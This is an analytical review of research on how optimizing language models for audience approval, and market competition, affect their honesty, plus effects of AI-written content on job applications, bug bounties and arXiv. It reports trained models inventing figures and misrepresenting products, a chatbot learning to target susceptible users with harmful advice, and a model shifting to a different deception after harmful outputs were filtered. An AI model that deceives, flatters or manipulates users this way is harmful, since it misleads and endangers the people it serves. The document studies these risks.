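El and Zou used two small open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short speech. In the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to get likes. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

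GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose between the messages. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not check details against the source.

In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source and is then trained to reproduce the one that most of the audience preferred. The second, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character in the audience thought of the two messages.

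Choosing the better of two answers is weak selection, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19 by the formula for best-of-n sampling. A model that perfectly imitated the winners would beat the untrained model in at most two thirds of contests. Each training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so a small advertiser could easily afford it.

### What counted as harm

GPT-4o answered a yes-or-no question about each message. For disinformation, the question was whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. One message counted as disinformation because the trained model gave a death toll of 80 where the source gave at least 78. A true figure from the model's general knowledge would also count, but a false claim without a number would not. For populism, the question was about charged phrases such as "take back", which some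 candidates would willingly use.

The other two questions concerned encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts and, for sales pitches, unfair or deceptive practices under American consumer law. In one example of misrepresentation, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand, 20 for each question, counting disinformation in speeches and in posts as separate questions. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 88 messages. Agreement was lowest for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts, at 16 out of 20.

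### Where the headline figures come from

El and Zou's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's. The harms, however, are relative increases in rates that were mostly low.

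The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs.

| Headline pair | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm in the run that produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales 6.3%, deception 14.0% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 5.7% |
| Votes 4.9%, disinformation 22.3% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.2% |
| Votes 4.9%, populism 12.5% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 8.5% |
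| Engagement 7.5%, disinformation 188.6% | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% |

The mixing doesn't consistently exaggerate the harm, since the matching figure for election disinformation is higher than the published one. The underlying rates matter more, and the next table gives them as the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB).

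| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
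| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. If the messages are treated as independent, only Qwen's two increases in social media disinformation are clearly larger than sampling noise. The paper's error estimates don't include this noise because they come from asking GPT-4o the same questions three times.

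Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, and this consistency is better evidence than most of the individual figures. The two exceptions were for Llama's social media disinformation, which fell under both methods even though its posts became more popular.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more than half their contests in every task, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased every time, while unsafe encouragement and social media disinformation each fell in three of four cases. Training on an audience's choices can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what the audience likes.

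The abstract emphasizes that the harms appeared even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. But the untrained models sometimes broke this instruction too, and more than 90% of the trained models' speeches and posts contained no invented numbers. In most cases, training weakened the instruction's effect but did not eliminate it. The prompts also asked for persuasive or popular messages, which alone may lead a model to embellish. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark of selling skill, reports that AI sales agents occasionally offered discounts that were not in their scripts, despite explicit instructions to follow the scripts.

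### How much dishonesty helped

Misleading pitches were too rare to explain the rise in sales. For Llama with text feedback, their share rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each additional one raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would account for only 0.16 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. The same calculation gives at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points for Qwen's social media posts. Boasts too vague for GPT-4o to flag may have contributed more. A company that checked for misleading pitches could probably discard the flagged ones and keep nearly all the extra sales.

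El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). This is close to the simulated result and suggests the improvement in persuasiveness was real. It provides little evidence about whether people reward deception, because only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading at the measured rate.

El and Zou did not train any models on randomly chosen drafts for comparison, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from selecting winners. The competing drafts in training also came from the same model, and no rival adapted to the winner, so the study tested only the first step of the race to the bottom that the paper warns about.

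### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

Williams and colleagues had produced much worse behaviour a year earlier with a similar model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in the experiments with booking and therapy chatbots. A second language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was considering selling the pharmacy's medication, and the trained model called the plan clever and advised on how to avoid being noticed. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

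The selection was stronger than El and Zou's, and the researchers deliberately simulated users who reward bad advice. The results therefore show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even without hints of gullibility in their backgrounds. In one variant, half the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others' only in saying that they liked red rather than blue. The model learned to give harmful advice to those who liked red, and learned it faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another variant, the users' profiles and opening messages contained no clues to their susceptibility, so the model had to work it out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

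### What later experiments found

Williams and colleagues had no real users, so they cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study with human judges. It reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a model better at convincing people its answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined that study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll, who had co-led the Williams study, was questioning evidence his own paper had relied on.

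The original experiment asked a model questions about stories, but cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model did not see the stories. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the settings, without human judges, and still consider training on user feedback risky. Their result suggests the judge's ability to check an answer matters a lot. El and Zou's audience couldn't check anything, whereas real customers can read reviews or return a product.

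The closest parallel to the sales task is a bargaining experiment by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*. A buyer and a seller each had a private price limit and exchanged offers and messages. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which El and Zou also used, only on its bargaining profit. Training the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gap between the two limits, depending on the algorithm. The seller's honesty, which GPT-5.2 rated from 0 to 4, fell by up to 0.72 points. Trained buyers also got better prices and became less honest. The drop in honesty held for goods in all four price ranges and with a second AI judge.

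Dishonest messages mattered more to buyers than to sellers. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's price advantage almost vanished. The trained seller kept its advantage but closed far fewer deals. Training both sides together reduced their combined gains by up to 14% of the total available, because more negotiations failed. This result comes closer to a harmful race than anything in El and Zou's experiment, although a buyer and a seller are not competing firms.

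Evidence from real audiences is mixed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models in political conversations with 76,977 British adults. Training open models to copy 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which resembles rejection fine-tuning, did not significantly increase persuasion. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies increased it by 2.3 percentage points. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

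Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive conversations contained more factual claims, and that using the reward model to choose replies added about one claim per conversation. Qwen's invented numbers may have a similar explanation, because if readers prefer specific posts, selection will favour specific details, including made-up ones.

Companies have begun to train models this way outside simulations. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, by Meta employees (2025), describes AdLlama, a model they trained to write advertisements and then A/B tested.

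### A goal or a changed style

El and Zou's results can be explained without assuming that the model wants to sell. After rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by 57%, the largest relative increase in the sales task, yet those pitches won only 50.1% of contests. If the model had been lying in order to sell, its pitches should have won more often. Training may just have taught it a more boastful style. Text feedback could teach a model more about its audience, but El and Zou note that the model may just be picking up stylistic cues that GPT-4o-mini prefers.

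The bargaining models look more goal-directed. The same model, trained for both roles, pushed prices down when buying and up when selling. A fixed style can't explain that, but the model could have learned two habits, each triggered by the role named in the prompt. The lost deals are also evidence that the models weren't pursuing profit skillfully, since a failed negotiation earned nothing.

After training, researchers could test whether a model has a goal by changing what wins, as they could with GPT-4o. They could tell El and Zou's trained model that its customers distrust enthusiastic pitches and will check every detail. A model trying to sell should become more restrained than an untrained model told the same thing, whereas a model whose style alone has changed should keep boasting. They could also describe a new way to win, such as including a certain harmless phrase because the shop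 promotes pitches that contain it, and check whether the trained model uses the phrase unasked more often than the untrained one.

The training process would not be safe just because the model had learned only a habit. When Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model in the booking task no longer learned to lie about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This could happen without the model planning to evade the filter, because users still rewarded answers that hid the error, and training kept the ones the filter missed.

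## Whether customers and competition favour the more flattering chatbot

The simulated users in these experiments rewarded answers, but real customers choose among finished products and can leave. A market acts as an optimizing process if products differ in some trait, that trait affects which products customers choose, and developers keep or copy the ones that sell. Chatbots could therefore become more flattering if customers prefer flattery, even if no developer intends it.

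Even a slight preference can have a large effect if customers keep acting on it. Suppose a candid chatbot and a flattering one start with the same number of users and gain no new ones. Each month the candid one keeps 90% of its users and the flattering one keeps 92%. The flattering one will have 57% of the remaining users after one year and 69% after three.

Customers and competition could easily fail to favour flattering chatbots, because chatbots may hardly differ in how much they flatter, or customers may choose by price or ability. A developer may also refuse to keep a trait that sells, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its April 2025 update. But flattery could spread without anyone wanting it if the most capable models happen to flatter. However it spreads, flattery matters only if it makes users worse off.

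### Flattering advice that moderated people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested both the harm from sycophancy and the demand for it. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger and how much tax a household owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they either had no conversation, talked for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked with a more sycophantic version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

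The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Without a conversation, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and the more sycophantic version by a statistically insignificant 0.03. The extra flattery therefore removed most of the effect of the advice, but it did not push people further apart than having no advice. If people had taken the arguments at face value, both versions should have widened the gap. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen it.

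Moving closer together is not necessarily an improvement, but on tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for flattery. In their model, users correct for the slant they expect, so only slant beyond that misleads them. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings, which fits this explanation, although frequent users may differ in other ways too.

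Participants did not prefer the more flattering chatbot. On a five-point scale, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These effects are small, and the last is only marginally significant. The underlying model mattered more. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were over five percentage points more likely to want it again. If the two effects add up, a developer could improve a model by this much, also make it this much more flattering, and still gain customers.

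To find out what companies supply, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

This is good evidence against a race towards ever more flattery, though it concerns models rather than the products people use. Each model answered single messages about economic decisions, with no memory of the user, and all models counted equally, however many customers they had. The researchers found no argument they could classify in about 27% of the responses and scored these as balanced, which would make any trend harder to see.

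### A choice among three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion about demand in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 Americans to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled assistants, all based on GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which assistant they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

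In a separate study, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of these assistants or to no AI for three weeks. Those with the affirming assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people, and there was no detectable difference in emotional well-being. The harm was small, and the researchers had made it easier to find by choosing topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

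But the people who became less satisfied with their social lives had no obvious reason to blame the assistant. They found their conversations with it more helpful than users of the neutral assistant found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks. Such customers would probably renew their subscriptions, making the product a commercial success.

### Why the two experiments differ

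| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Set decisions, most with money at stake | The user's own personal problem |
| Comparison | Ordinary flattery with more flattery | Affirmation with neutrality and challenge |
| Experience before choosing | One conversation of about three minutes | Three turns with each assistant |
| Preference | Slightly favoured ordinary flattery | 54.6% chose affirmation |

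The studies may disagree mostly because they used different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from the neutral assistant's answers in a second step, so it was less affirming than an ordinary chatbot. Their result shows that many people prefer some affirmation to none, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's shows that people don't want more than they usually get. Both would be true if demand rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. Competition would push chatbots towards that point and keep them there, which would also explain why all 102 models were sycophantic but newer ones were not more so. Training on human ratings could produce the same pattern without competition.

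How much flattery users like best probably also depends on the topic. Someone who asks about tax wants the right figure, and praise gets in the way, while someone who describes a quarrel with a friend may want comfort as well as advice. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on matters closer to a person's identity, and their participants were less likely to ask for AI help with moral decisions than with other decisions.

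People's preferences also differ, and in the three-way choice 45.4% preferred one of the less affirming assistants. If several companies compete, these people can find a product that suits them, but a company that offers only one version has reason to give everyone the most popular one.

Neither experiment followed customers for months. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update came closer because it recorded real use, and users were more likely to return daily to the flattering version. That version may have differed in other ways, but the result gives reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots had already reached the most popular level of flattery. A better experiment would give people neutral, ordinary and extra-flattering versions for both practical and personal questions, and follow them long enough to see which versions they kept using.

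Some users can already tell when a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people had noticed that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT praised. Others, often isolated or distressed, sought affirmation. The researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the study does not show how common either group is. Comparing competing chatbots, as the first group did, could help users protect themselves from flattery even if no single company was trustworthy.

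### When competition can serve the user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can provide this protection under certain conditions. In its example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI's goals include both the patient's recovery and the use of its sponsor's drug. Suppose an AI's payoff is the patient's health, plus a bonus b if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. With k AIs, the average payoff is health plus b/k whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the biases cancel out.

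The general assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs matches the user's own payoff u:

w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c ≈ u(a, y).

Here, a is the user's action, y is the unknown state of the world, and Uᵢ is the payoff of provider i. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error in the match. In the drug example, each weight is 1/k, c is −b/k, and ε is zero.

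In one version of the model, the user evaluates all the providers and then uses only the best. Let U* be what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider. By the theorem, the user gets at least U* − 2ε in any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

The proof starts by assuming that the user gets less than this. Any provider could then win the user by behaving exactly as the aligned provider would. Since no provider gains by doing so, each does at least as well under the existing arrangement, and the weighted average of their payoffs is at least as high too. That average is within ε of the user's payoff in every situation, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off than with the aligned provider, which contradicts the assumption.

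Asking several AIs is not enough, because the providers also have to respond to competition. Collina and colleagues construct an example in which two providers ignore each other, and the user falls short of the best outcome even after combining their advice. In small simulations with up to six providers, adding a second provider usually improved the user's outcome in the worst equilibrium significantly.

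The protection weakens when providers share a bias. Suppose every provider gains b, say 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whenever a user relies on AI instead of asking a friend, and otherwise wants what the user wants. Every provider gets this bonus, so averaging across providers doesn't remove it. The best choice of c reduces ε to b/2, and under the theorem the user could then lose as much as b, or 0.2. Adding more providers with the same bias would not reduce this possible loss.

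The theorem also assumes that the user can work out how good each provider is. Many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the assistant that made them feel understood. Competition to provide that feeling would serve them if it was all they wanted, but if they also wanted sound advice, providers would be competing on feeling understood as a proxy for both. In the model, providers care about what the user does rather than about being chosen, but real companies earn money from being chosen. This would give them an additional reason to serve users who judge well and to flatter those who don't.

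Two other assumptions in the model fit chatbots imperfectly. The first is that each provider commits to fixed behaviour before the user chooses, while real companies can update a product after customers have come to depend on it. The second is that there is only one kind of user, while a real market could serve people who want criticism and still fail those whom flattery harms.

### Companion apps and Character.AI

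Companion apps, which people use for company or to talk with invented characters, are the hardest case for the view that competition will correct the problem. Flattery makes a chatbot worse at giving tax advice, but feeling understood is what customers want from a companion. Subscriptions and advertising both bring in more money when customers keep coming back, whether they enjoy the company or find it hard to stop.

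It is unclear how often this attachment does harm. Ibrahim and colleagues note that surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but anxious or depressed people may seek out such conversations more. Their three-week study used a general assistant with a sycophantic prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about companion apps, where people may talk to the same character for years.

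Character.AI, one of the best-known companies in this market, has faced much more serious allegations. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026, republished from CNN). Other families also sued, and in early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. By then it had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

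Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of its app, brand and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney was to pay $20 million for a separate package that included a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Dent (2026) called the buyer a "mystery company" in Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The cash part of the buyer's bid was $24.7 million, and a court hearing was still to come in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai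 sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

Character.AI acknowledged in court papers that legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy, but its business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reported for 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from that reporting given in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The bankruptcy therefore does not show that customers had rejected a harmful product.

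Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice by state attorneys general that put the app's monthly users at more than 20 million. With 20 million users, peak revenue would be about 27 cents per user per month, compared with 50 cents for computing. Many people liked the app enough to return, but they did not bring in enough money to cover its costs. The market worked against the business because it was expensive to run, while the pressure over harm to children came mainly from families, courts and regulators.

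Whatever made the characters engaging may also survive the company's bankruptcy, because the buyer is acquiring the models and about 21 million user accounts. The attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. If the new owner makes major changes in response, regulation will have interrupted the copying that market selection depends on.

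### Investors and advertising

Investors can keep a company alive long after its customers have stopped covering its costs. Character.AI was valued at $1 billion in 2023 after raising $150 million, although its chief executive later told a court that it had always struggled to make a profit. Koebler argues that many AI companies face similar costs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, and Google and Meta can subsidize AI with advertising revenue.

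If so, a firm's survival depends more on its access to money than on how much its chatbot flatters people, and competition between firms should select only weakly for flattery. Investors may strengthen that selection inside a firm, however. If they judge a company by its growth, managers have a reason to set targets such as OpenAI's 2025 goal of 5% more daily users, and to choose the chatbot versions most likely to meet them.

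How a company makes money also affects which versions it prefers. Suppose an hour of conversation costs 2 cents to run. If a subscriber on a fixed price talks for an extra hour, the company loses 2 cents, so it wants that person to renew but not necessarily to talk for longer. If the company can instead show 5 cents' worth of advertisements in that hour, it gains 3 cents, so longer conversations are profitable in themselves.

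Character.AI introduced advertisements in its app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. It also switched to cheaper computing and began adapting openly available models instead of building its own. Its computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to an average of about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026, but even with advertising it was still losing $8–9 million a month in August. As conversations become cheaper to run, however, other companies will have more reason to prolong them so they can show more advertising.

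Advertising could also bias a chatbot's advice towards particular products. Competition might correct this, because rival chatbots may have different advertisers, like the drug companies in Collina and colleagues' example. But every chatbot company that depends on advertising benefits from longer conversations, so comparing these companies' chatbots may not help users find one without a bias towards prolonging conversations.

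## Cheap AI-written content and the measures people rely on

AI can also do harm when it gives its users exactly what they ask for. A job applicant who wants a better cover letter gets one, but so do all the other applicants, and employers can no longer learn much from cover letters. In these cases people supply the goals, and AI only makes it easier to score well. Employers, software maintainers and research funders all use written work as a proxy for something harder to check, and AI has changed how reliable that proxy is.

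### Why effort made writing informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence proposed that an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. A cover letter can do this without containing any useful facts, as long as it is worth writing for good candidates and not for bad ones.

Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are able, and a tailored letter raises a candidate's expected earnings by $20. Candidates write one if they value the time and effort it takes at less than $20. In the table, this value falls for everyone, but it is always three times as high for a less able candidate.

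| Cost to an able candidate | Cost to a less able candidate | Who sends a letter | Able share of senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $90 | Nobody | – |
| $10 | $30 | Able candidates | 100% |
| $1 | $3 | Everyone | 30% |

When the costs are $10 and $30, an employer can hire anyone who sent a letter and be sure of getting an able worker, but when they are $1 and $3, choosing among the senders is no better than choosing at random. The employer then has no reason to reward letters, but everyone keeps sending them because a candidate who leaves one out may look careless.

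Cheaper writing can also make a letter more informative, as it does here when the costs fall from $30 and $90 to $10 and $30. Bo Cowgill, interviewed in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can make candidates look more alike or reveal differences in skill more clearly, depending on the conditions. The result depends largely on who gains most from AI. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that an AI tool for writing cover letters improved weaker writers' letters the most, which makes it more likely that candidates will look more alike.

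### Job applications

The tool was on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short tasks. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored a large share of the applications from 0 to 18, mainly by how closely the applicant engaged with the job. An application that nearly copied another by the same person lost its points for tailoring.

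The table compares applications before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "Better" means one standard deviation better. The later figures cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024, except for the number of applications.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a better application | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better reputation on the site | $28 | $46 |
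| Extra chance of five-star work from a hired worker with a better application | 5 points | None detectable |

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to prefer tailored job applications because tailoring predicted good work, even though the average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing. After ChatGPT, tailoring no longer predicted good work, but employers still paid something for it. Applications written with the job site's own AI tool scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for all applications before ChatGPT, and those that took longer to write scored lower.

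Reputation partly replaced the written application. Reputation still predicted five-star work, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that the traits employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Reputation also doesn't help people who have never been hired on the site, and they sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 13%.

Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by simulating the earlier market without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, which compensated employers for hiring less able workers, so workers bore most of the loss. The real market was less affected in some ways. Applications kept some influence, and the share of hired workers who completed their jobs fell by only about 1%.

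Employers might recover some of the information if they knew which applicants had used AI. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. On Freelancer.com, however, employers can't see who used the site's AI tool.

### Reports of security flaws

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. A detailed report used to be good evidence of a real flaw, because its author had usually studied the code. Phones, cars and televisions use curl, a free program for transferring data. Its small team began a bounty programme in April 2019. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

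Many of the vulnerability reports sent to curl came from AI and described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian-language news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The team therefore had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven.

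The reports then improved, and by April the confirmed share was back to 15–16% (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*), although almost every report now involved AI. The next table combines these shares with Stenberg's estimates of how fast reports arrived, scaled so that 2024 has 100 reports.

| | Reports | Share confirmed | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | About 15% | About 15 |
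| 2025 | About 225 | Under 5% | Under 11 |
| Spring 2026 | About 450 | 15–16% | About 70 |

It is unclear how much of the recovery came from ending the payments, because AI tools were improving at the same time and curl returned in March to HackerOne, a reporting platform it had left a month earlier. Evidence from programmes that still paid suggests that money mattered. Reports to Bugcrowd, a platform for paid programmes, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In October Google suspended its open-source bounty programme, which pays up to $31,337, because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated reports were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). However, HackerOne's chief executive told reporters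 that AI-assisted reports on its platform were also getting better.

Proof can also replace effort as a sign that a bug report is worth reading. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google had asked for stronger evidence in March, though this evidently did not solve its problem. GitHub, which hosts software projects, asks newcomers to include a working demonstration of the flaw. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* notes that AI can now produce such a demonstration from a prompt or two. But a demonstration is still informative when it takes no effort to make, because maintainers can run it to see whether it works, while an employer has no such quick test for a cover letter.

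Demonstrating a flaw doesn't show that it matters. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains that AI models find strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the team spent hours reducing the list to one. Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), quote a larger example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

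From 27 July 2026, GitHub's payments for reported flaws depend partly on the researcher's reputation (GitHub, 2026). Researchers in an invitation-only tier get $1,000 for a minor flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one, while others get $250 and $10,000. Newcomers can send up to four reports while they establish a record, and can qualify for the higher tier with one critical finding or seven minor ones, among other routes. Someone who qualifies through minor flaws would earn $1,750 for work that pays an established researcher $7,000. Newcomers can still take part, but the system makes starting less worthwhile, especially for people who are still learning.

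### Papers and grant applications

arXiv, the main site where researchers share papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that until recently they only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than anyone could normally write. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions grew fastest in the AI category, rising more than sixfold in two years. The Chinese journalist 闻乐 (2026) reported that the site's concerns include "salami papers", which split one piece of research into several publications.

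The submission counts show that the number of papers someone writes is becoming a weaker sign of how much work that person has done. The counts don't measure quality, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that papers are getting worse.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two submissions a month, including rejected papers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted a similar limit a year earlier. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), relatively few lead researchers averaged more than six applications a year, but AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40. According to Ohio State University, the NIH now considers at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, with exceptions for training and conference grants, and does not accept applications substantially developed by AI as original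 work.

A cap on submissions restores some of the lost information, because each submission uses up a place. If the cap is six, a researcher with 20 ideas has to choose the best six, and reviewers don't have to read the rest. But a researcher with only weak ideas can also send six, so the cap does little to help reviewers tell researchers apart.

A cap does not necessarily reduce the workload either. The site received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 1,350 a day, almost the same rate as in September, which is a day shorter. Growth may have stopped, but one month is too short to tell. Coauthors of several papers may also be able to get around the cap by taking turns submitting them.

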